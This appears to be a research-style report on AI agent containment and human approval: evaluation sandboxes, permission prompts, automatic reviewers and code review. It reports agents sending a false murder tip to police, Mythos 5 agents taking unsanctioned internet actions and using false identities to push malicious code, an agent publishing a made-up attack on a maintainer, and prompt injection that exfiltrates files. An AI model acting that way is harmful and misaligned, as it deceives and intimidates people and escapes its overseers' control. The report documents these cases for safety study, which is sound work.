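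The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), one of the pages was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site gave no description of a suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

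The police department received the tip on 18 July, but it was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The recipient's screening stopped it, as PyPI's security systems had stopped the harmful package. Anthropic discovered the submission 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 or 8 October. The department called the delay unacceptable. A more convincing tip, with a name and telephone number, might have taken up investigators' time for weeks before anyone at Anthropic knew about it.

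*Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department, which processed none of them. After Anthropic briefed the White House, officials said AI companies must notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models.

Anthropic announced at the same time that it had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It said access would stay off until it had confirmed that its monitoring could "reliably catch behaviors like these". When Anthropic tested its new tools on the cases it described, they blocked every one, but this is weaker evidence of how they would handle new cases. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, welcomed the disclosure but told TechCrunch that it underlined the need for independent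 verification.

The cut-off applies only to evaluations, so it would not have prevented every incident in the disclosure. In one case, Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee during ordinary internal use, while helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project. For such work, Anthropic is moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment.

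### Boundaries in a prompt and in the network

Anthropic's prompts in the hacking tests stated that the models had no internet access. This was false and did not block access, and it may have done harm by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead, an instruction that still applies if the network is misconfigured.

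An instruction works only if its author anticipated the situation and the model obeys. Anthropic had forbidden Haiku 4.5 to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, give out personal data, or send anything destructive. The instructions did not mention forms in general, so they did not cover the police form. Unlike a list of forbidden actions, an allowlist blocks anything its author forgot to include.

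A network rule does not depend on the model's judgment. If the only connection out of a sandbox leads to the service that runs the model, a request to PyPI fails even if the model treats PyPI as simulated. Anthropic's August rules make this restriction the default for hacking tests and require the keys to that service to stay outside the sandbox.

Someone also has to check that the rule works. Before July, Anthropic and Irregular thought they had an enforced boundary when they had only the sentence in the prompt. The August rules require a check before every evaluation. Partners should also have the model try to escape its sandbox under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should confirm that each exercise has a solution, because agents that cannot complete a task often look for a way around it, as OpenAI's agents did.

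Network rules are less useful when a test needs the live web. Reading a police web page and sending a tip through it can use the same connection to the same site, so an allowlist of sites could not block one without blocking the other. A filter could block submissions, but it would have to recognise every kind of request that changes something on the server. This may be why Anthropic turned off internet access completely until it could trust its monitoring.

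### The costs of testing offline

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its partners' hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. Higher-risk training tasks stopped for several weeks, and some were still awaiting human review at the end of August. The company restarted the hacking tests with a classifier, an automatic monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person.

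Anthropic also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. The effort began in April, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer, so it was not mainly a result of the incidents. It shows how much work isolation can require at a company that runs many agents. Despite this work, Anthropic says that it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

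The loss of realism is harder to measure. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that a claim about safety is only as sound as the test behind it. An offline test can use saved web pages, but these do not change or respond as live sites do, and a model may detect the difference.

Models can behave differently in tests than in real use, so an artificial test can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' responses to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six behaved safely less often in OpenAI's evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was testing changed the results substantially, and a false description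 moved them in the opposite direction from a true one.

Anthropic's recent models seem increasingly likely to act on the idea that they are in a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found signs of this in 43% of behavioural audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour. The figures compare models rather than online and offline tests, so they do not measure the effect of cutting live internet access, but they make any loss of realism more worrying.

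The July incidents also raised the question of how models would behave on the real internet, which offline tests have trouble answering. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, its newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the result does not show whether they would have held back if the systems had been real. Testing that directly would require giving a model access to real systems, which the cut-off prevents. A very close imitation of the internet would help, but it would be expensive to build and could still contain clues that it was simulated.

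For these reasons, a permanent ban might make evaluations safer but their results harder to trust. Anthropic's August rules allowed exceptions for hacking tests if the company and the outside evaluator could reliably detect and stop runs that went beyond their declared scope. The October decision applied a similar condition to all internal evaluations, including ordinary web tasks like the one that produced the police tip.

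### Australian guidance for test environments

Australia's cyber security authorities now give similar advice to any organisation that tests AI for hacking or cyber defence. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) recommended that organisations isolate agents, use overlapping layers of security and increase agents' autonomy only as confidence in them grows. On 12 November, the Australian government published more specific guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*. It covers higher-risk tests in which agents can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, as well as tests with reduced safeguards.

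The guidance cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It advises organisations to first work out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access, then limit its permissions and give it short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke. These limits would not have closed the connection in Anthropic's tests, but working out how an agent could misuse the network might have led someone to check it.

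Organisations should also test their emergency shutdown procedures and check that operators can isolate a system or stop a test. A rehearsal would show whether staff can act in time, but they first have to notice that something is wrong. Nobody noticed during the hour the Mythos 5 package was online, or for more than two months after the false police tip.

The guidance is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests, which is sensible because neither Anthropic nor Irregular correctly understood the whole set-up. It does not cover agents in everyday use, which often need the live connections that testers can switch off.

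## Permission prompts in Claude Code and proposals for better approval

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the user's own computer and can use their files and internet connection. At first Anthropic relied mainly on the user to control it, so Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), this was workable because the average user was a developer who could read a command and judge its risks.

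Users developed approval fatigue within weeks. Anthropic found that they approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the number of requests grew.

### What an approval rate leaves out

A high approval rate can result from either careful or careless review. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of all requests. An inattentive reviewer who rejects 3% at random has the same approval rate, but also approves 97% of the dangerous requests.

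A rising approval rate is ambiguous too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared earlier and later reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and they left 22% fewer comments per review. Yu and colleagues think habit is the more likely explanation, but they had no direct measure of the code's quality, so the reviewers may have had good reason to approve more and comment less.

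The Gradient Institute's idea of planting known bad items would settle the question if the testers also counted rejections of harmless requests. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether people refuse dangerous commands in permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the test. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command that had been planted there. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. That is below 23%, the lowest estimate of the catch rate needed to stop harmful messages spreading between agents.

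Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, since even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. The problem may be smaller in practice, because the testers had no code of their own to lose, and a developer with a live database at stake might check more carefully. Anthropic used the result to justify a change to its product, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

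By August 2026, users were rejecting only 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because people can reject a safe plan when they want something else. Still, a plan gives the user something to think about. Most approval prompts in current products show only a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

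Many users had stopped reviewing requests. About half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises any code the script contains.

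In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. An action can do damage that doesn't show up in the code, such as deleting data or exposing a password. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices approved actions without a close look more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more prompts.

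Some products let users turn one approval into a standing permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure rather than growing trust. A product that inferred a user's wishes from past approvals could therefore turn decisions made while tired or rushed into permanent permissions.

### Replacing approvals with a sandbox and an automatic reviewer

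Anthropic's first remedy was to ask users less often. In October 2025 it added a sandbox in which Claude Code can change files in the working folder and contact approved servers without asking. The user sees a prompt when the agent tries to go beyond those limits. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why the sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network. An agent with open network access could send out the user's private keys, and an agent that could change any file could break out of the sandbox and reach the network.

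The second remedy, auto mode, gives the remaining approvals to another AI model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains that reading files and editing them within the project need no check. Most other actions go through a quick filter, which either allows them or sends them to a slower stage that reasons before deciding. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so these cannot mislead it in the way that Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors.

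Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The reviewer missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The quick filter alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones.

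In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. A request to "clean up" a proposed code change, for instance, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the automatic reviewers in three coding agents and found that they did better when the limits of the user's permission were explicit.

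In the test with planted commands, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89.0%). The human testers caught six that auto mode missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate to only 89.6%.

Evidence from real use also favors auto mode, but it is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

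Auto mode became the default for Anthropic's main individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), newer versions start in it on every plan. Claude Code therefore no longer asks most new users to approve each action. It goes back to asking for approval if the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

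### Supervision by interruption

Even before that change, experienced users had moved away from approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Users also interrupted Claude more often as they gained experience, rising from 5% of turns (stretches of work after a user's message) to about 9%.

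Anthropic interprets this as users changing strategy, from checking every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but most interruptions seem to have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). In another 17%, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

An interruption also comes after the agent has started, so it works well for a bad edit, which the user can undo, but badly for a message the agent has already sent. In its later account, Anthropic adds that users find it harder to notice an agent going wrong as its commands become more ambitious, and that the approach is much less likely to work with several agents at once.

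### Three ways to contain the same model

Anthropic uses a different kind of isolation for each of its three main agent products. Claude.ai, the chat service, runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code uses its sandbox. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code on the user's computer in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system.

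| Product | Isolation | Cost | Demands on the user | What a failure could damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | Temporary container | Start-up time; no access to the user's own files | None | The container on Anthropic's servers |
| Claude Code | Sandbox with human approval | Little delay | Must understand commands | The local workspace |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine | Starting a whole simulated computer | No commands to judge | Files in the folders the user has shared |

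The designs differ mainly because they have different users. A developer can usually tell whether a command is safe, but an office worker may not be able to, so asking the office worker to approve it would provide little protection. Cowork therefore has a fixed boundary, and the user decides only which folders to put inside it.

Strong isolation proved inconvenient. Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's main program outside but left code execution inside. It also moved locally installed add-on tools out, because they were hard to audit inside and some needed to work with other programs on the computer. Anthropic says moving the main program had minimal effect on security. Still, both moves fit the gradual rise in permeability that Babcock and colleagues warned about.

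One failure of Cowork's isolation came through Anthropic's own servers, which were on the allowlist because Cowork cannot work without them. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's documents to a stranger's Anthropic account. The egress control allowed the upload because it checked only the destination address. Anthropic fixed this by adding a check that rejects requests made with any account key other than the user's. It now considers an allowlist entry to grant every function available at that destination. OpenAI's package service had also illustrated this lesson.

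Isolation can also make an agent harder to monitor. Many companies run security software that monitors every program on their employees' computers, but it cannot track activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, which it detects only as a single program. Anthropic lets administrators export a log of events afterwards, but acknowledges that this does not replace live monitoring. A company may therefore limit the damage the agent can do but take longer to notice that something is wrong.

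Two other failures involved the user's consent. In some versions of Claude Code, a downloaded project could run code before the user had said whether to trust it. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the answer. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt, and Claude sent out secret credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. A permission prompt would have offered weak protection, because the person approving the action had already asked for it. Egress controls and keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach do not depend on that person's judgment.

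### Schulman's proposal for informed approval

John Schulman, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, proposed a more demanding kind of approval in a short talk in December 2023, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. He worried that if AI outperformed people at nearly every job, companies run by AIs could operate much faster than those run by people, and competition would push everyone to hand over more decisions.

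Schulman suggested that an AI should ask for human approval before any consequential action, such as a large transaction or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just click "OK". The AI might first have to teach them the background and perhaps quiz them.

He called the idea deeply flawed because it would slow things down, which would create pressure to abandon it. He thought a more serious problem was that regulators, once involved, would face pressure to stop AIs from doing jobs they could do perfectly well. His example was the New York subway, which still has conductors because their union lobbied for them.

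Schulman wanted the AI to enforce the rule, but the incidents of July 2026 show that a model can find reasons to continue when it should stop. Software outside the model could enforce part of the rule, such as a limit on payments, but could not easily recognise every action that seriously affects someone. The AI would also write both the lesson and the quiz, so a person could answer every question correctly and still be misled. A separate system or a second person could set the questions from records that the AI cannot change.

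### Does better information improve approval?

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to testing Schulman's idea, although no one had to pass a quiz. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Misled by text in a supplier's note, the agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so the request itself doesn't reveal the problem.

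Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
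| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

People who understood more approved fewer unsafe requests, which supports Schulman. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, since each had only 20 participants. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They might do worse at work, where unsafe requests are much rarer.

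Hossain and colleagues also tried using the monitoring software behind the screen to block actions directly. For one agent, unsafe actions then went through in 5.0% of test cases, down from 43.3%. If software can establish the facts well enough to inform a reviewer, letting it enforce the limit too may sometimes be safer.

Asking people to set rules in advance did not improve protection in one study. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions. People who were asked about every action blocked 59.6% of these. Those who first wrote rules for four kinds of action blocked about 40%, because 81% of their rules were "ask me", and they then approved two-thirds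 of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan added some participants to this group without random assignment, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

In a third group, an AI model decided which actions needed human approval. It referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them, so the weak point was the human decision. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all seven, but also three actions that the task required.

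### When the reviewer trusts the machine

Automation bias can mislead even a reviewer who has plenty of time and attention. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic jobs to do with an AI agent that an attacker had compromised. In one, a hidden note in a job application led the agent to recommend the wrong candidate. Only 8.6% of participants noticed anything wrong, and technical experts were sometimes easier to deceive than others. Security warnings often increased people's trust because they made the agent seem open about its risks. Li and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt the work and take little effort to check.

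The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra work. A permission prompt has the same imbalance if approving takes one click but refusing means finding another way to do the task.

Explanations can mislead as well as inform. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), AI advice raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the advice was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their own answer 92% of the time if the advice had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time if it had one. Citations also made physicians more willing to accept correct advice, so removing them would have a drawback. Under Schulman's proposal, a well-argued request might likewise win approval whether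 or not the action was wise.

The strength of automation bias varies by setting. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found it in only about 7% of cases when pathologists used an AI aid, and they were often reluctant to give up their first opinion even when the AI was right. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent but seemed to make it more severe. These results may differ from those for permission prompts because the pathologists had formed an opinion before they saw the AI's, while someone answering a prompt usually starts from the agent's request.

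### A budget for reviewers

Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 outputs a day and a person spends three minutes reviewing each. That takes 500 hours a day, or 84 reviewers if each can read carefully for six hours. Anthropic eliminated 84% of permission prompts with sandboxing. If the company could keep the same share of its outputs inside a sandbox, the work would fall to 80 hours. But this helps only with intermediate work, because anything meant for customers eventually has to leave the sandbox.

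The company could save time by reviewing faster, but more harmful outputs would get through. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 outputs are harmful and reviewers perform as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did. With short descriptions, the work takes about 45 hours and 55 harmful outputs get through. With the best screen, it takes 92 hours and 24 get through. Reviewers using the best screen also reject about 1,400 harmless outputs instead of 825, which leaves more rejections for someone to handle.

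An automatic reviewer as accurate as Anthropic's was in March 2026 would flag 83 of the 100 harmful outputs and about 40 harmless ones. Checking those 123 outputs at three minutes each would take people just over six hours. The other 17 harmful outputs would be released without human review. If people then wrongly approved 24% of the flagged harmful outputs, another 20 would be released, more than doubling the total. These rates come from different tests, so the totals are only illustrative, but they show how letting people overrule an automatic block can make the system less safe.

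The company could also have people review only the most important decisions. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), the Microsoft engineers Mehta and Agarwal recommend keeping human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences and restricting the agent's environment to make other actions safe. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, the company would have 80 such outputs a day. Five reviewers could spend 20 minutes on each, long enough for an explanation and a quiz. The company would still need a reliable way to identify those 80 beforehand.

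Measuring how often the reviewers catch harmful outputs would cost much less than employing them. If the company planted 100 harmful outputs among the real ones, it could estimate this rate to within about ten percentage points, using five hours of reviewing time. It would have to repeat the test with new examples as its agents changed.

### Judgments on which experts disagree

More time cannot fully solve the problem when even experts disagree about what is good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to judge research proposals written by an AI model. They kept 92 pairs in which one proposal had scored clearly higher than the other, and estimated that human judges would agree with the experts' preference 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best AI model they tested agreed 60% of the time.

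To get the estimate, Baig and colleagues took a score for each proposal from a researcher other than the two who had supplied the original label, then checked whether those scores favoured the same proposal as the label. A stricter comparison, limited to pairs of proposals where one other researcher had scored both, gave 83% but covered only 50 pairs.

Both figures probably overstate how often experts would agree on ordinary proposals, because the researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores and the benchmark includes only preferences they felt strongly about. Before discussion and filtering, estimated agreement was 53%. Even when experts agree, they can share a mistake.

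A company could ask three people to review each proposal and go with the majority. If each independently matched the experts' choice 77% of the time, the majority would match it about 87% of the time. The gain would be smaller if the reviewers tended to make the same mistakes. For 10,000 outputs a day, three reviewers would need 1,500 hours in total, compared with 500 for one.

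## Human review of AI-written code before it is merged

Approving a change to a shared software project affects everyone who uses the program, whereas approving a command in Claude Code mostly risks the approver's own files. Shared projects required this approval long before AI agents existed, so they show how well human review works when AI greatly increases the amount of work to review.

### Pull requests

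Most contributors to a shared project cannot change the official code directly. They edit a copy and open a pull request, a proposal to merge their changes into the official version. The request shows every line they added or removed. Other people comment on it, automated tests usually run, and the contributor may revise the code several times. A maintainer, who makes the final decision, then merges the request or closes it.

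One maintainer's decision can affect many people. Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the library is downloaded about 130 million times a month.

Review before merging has some advantages over a permission prompt. The reviewer sees the whole change in its final form and can take days to examine it. The reviewer also didn't ask for the work, so has less reason to want it finished. If a bad change gets through, a maintainer can restore the earlier code, though users may already have run the bad code.

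### Who answers for the code in Linux

Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, email their changes as "patches", but maintainers decide on them in much the same way. Each patch carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a named person certifies their right to submit the code under the project's licence.

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add a Signed-off-by line to a patch, because only a human can legally make that certification. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check that it complies with the licence and take full responsibility for it. An assistant that finds a bug must try to reproduce it unless it is trivial, write and test a fix, and list anything it could not verify, but it must never send anything itself.

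This creates two human checks, first by the submitter and then by the maintainer. The submitter's check adds no work for the project, but a maintainer cannot see whether the submitter read the code. A signature identifies who is responsible for a patch, which may encourage care but does not prove that the submitter took it. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* therefore also require submitters to understand their entire submission and be ready to answer questions about it. Maintainers may reject changes without detailed review if the submitter does not understand them, according to a passage of the guidelines posted to the Linux kernel mailing list.

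Linux kernel maintainers also agreed at a meeting in late 2025 to require contributors to disclose their use of AI, and the rule took effect with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Patches written with AI help were supposed to carry an "Assisted-by" tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of the 18,533 changes in a recent version had the tag, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors had never heard of the rule, and others ignored it.

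One developer on the Linux kernel mailing list argued that the rule was unenforceable, because nobody could definitively prove that AI wrote a patch, and that it penalised only honest people. Another replied that anyone who deceived the maintainers would lose their trust and face stricter review. At their meeting in Prague on 8 October 2026, the maintainers decided to drop the tag, and the policy no longer mentions it. The separate guidelines still ask contributors to be open about where their code came from.

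Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, supports this change. He wants contributors to understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use. That month he submitted ten patches of his own. Claude Code had written the implementation, the tests and the first documentation under his direction. According to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), reviewers then found a race condition in the patches, a fault that appears only when operations happen in an unlucky order. Torvalds had missed it, so even an expert's patches need review by a second person.

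### The malicious change that a maintainer rejected

Sign-off rules assume that a real person is responsible for each submission. In July 2026, AI agents invented people during testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. The institute was comparing two simulated computer networks on which agents had to solve a hacking challenge. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

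In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public was also suspicious of the code and examined it in an isolated environment. The technical report, as quoted by Willison (2026), suggests that the agent had mistaken the project for part of the challenge. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

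AISI had deliberately made the test permissive. It gave the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking, and did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. In several runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules, although some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that models in these conditions attacked real targets. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary customers' agents would do this. The maintainer still received the malicious pull request in the same way as any other.

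The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Until then, the project depended on its own reviewers and users. AISI writes that several of the agents' attempts nearly succeeded, and that "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" stopped them. AISI is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

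The outcome was better than in Anthropic's tests, where Mythos 5 published a harmful package without needing anyone's approval and 15 systems ran it. But one refusal is very little evidence of how reliable maintainers are. If they caught only half of such attempts, this result would still have had a 50% chance of happening.

### Twice the pull requests and less human review

Most AI-written code comes from people trying to do their jobs, and the main problem for reviewers is its volume. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its goal in the tenth month.

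| Measure | Before the goal | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because the company had more active developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The typical reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. This suggests that each person's capacity for careful review hardly changed. The share of requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total had also tripled, the number with no human review grew roughly ninefold.

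The median request also grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so counting requests understates how much more code there was to read.

Despite this, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The decline doesn't show that human review was unnecessary, because automated review expanded at the same time and may have caught faults that people would otherwise have found. Someone has to notice a fault before reverting it, and with fewer people reading the code, some faults may go unnoticed for longer. The measure also misses outages and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain.

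Employees with little reason to sabotage their employer wrote these requests, so a low revert rate is almost no evidence of how the same process would handle a malicious stranger.

After adjusting for size, the company's AI-written requests took about 20% longer than others to get from their first human review to merging. The company still doubled its output because it sent many requests through AI review and automatic approval instead of human review. A volunteer project that required human approval would have had to let its queue grow or reject more requests unread.

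He and colleagues could not establish exactly how much of the extra output was due to AI. Their estimates range from about 1.5 times the earlier output to the full 2.09 times. They also chose an unusually favourable case, a company that was keen on AI and did not limit spending on AI tools.

### More code but few extra releases

Across a much larger group, coding activity rose far more than releases did. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and measured coding activity in commits, which are saved sets of changes. Autocomplete tools raised commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But developers who used AI produced only 30% more releases than those who did not, according to MIT Sloan. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose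 moderately and total usage did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means one is a poor substitute for the other. In the formula economists commonly use, output is (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where A is AI effort, H is human effort and both start at 1. If H stays at 1, output cannot rise by more than 26%, however large A becomes. The equal weights are only illustrative, but the example shows how a large increase in coding can produce a small increase in finished software.

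Review is only one of the human steps that might cause this. IT Brew reports that interactive agents raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%, so most of the gain disappeared before any reviewer saw the code. Developers may have discarded or rewritten much of what the agents produced, and AI may need more lines to do the same job. Review directly affects only the last stage, between the pull request and the release, and testing and decisions about what to ship also affect that stage. A release can also bundle many changes, so a project on a fixed schedule could merge twice as much without releasing more often.

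The same figures do suggest that each request became harder to review. If all the extra lines went into pull requests, the average request was about five times as long as before.

### Volunteers and the cost of refusing

An agent can write a pull request in minutes at almost no cost to its owner, but a maintainer still has to read it. Ten unwanted requests a week at half an hour each would take five hours, which is a lot for someone working unpaid in their spare time.

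Shambaugh writes that matplotlib, like many other projects, has had a surge of low-quality contributions made with coding agents. The project now requires a human to be involved in any new code and to show that they understand it. In February 2026, MJ Rathbun, an agent running on OpenClaw, proposed a small speed improvement. Willison (2026) writes that the agent was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue". According to a reader's comment under Shambaugh's post, the project had left this task open for new contributors to practise on. Even a correct solution from an agent would therefore have defeated the purpose.

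Shambaugh closed the request. The agent then published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity, using personal information it had found online and details it had made up. It later apologised, but it kept submitting code to other projects.

It is unclear how far the agent acted on its own. Shambaugh thought that probably nobody had told it to attack him. According to the title of one of his later posts, its operator came forward. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* warns that people overhype such agents, and that much of the activity on Moltbook clearly came from humans.

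Whoever was responsible, the attack gave the reviewer more to lose by refusing than by approving. Shambaugh did not give in, but he believes that the same attack would work today on the right person. A volunteer may face a public accusation without the support that a company can give an employee who rejects a colleague's code, and may decide that the next doubtful request isn't worth an argument. Intimidation, like approval fatigue, can therefore cause human review to fail.

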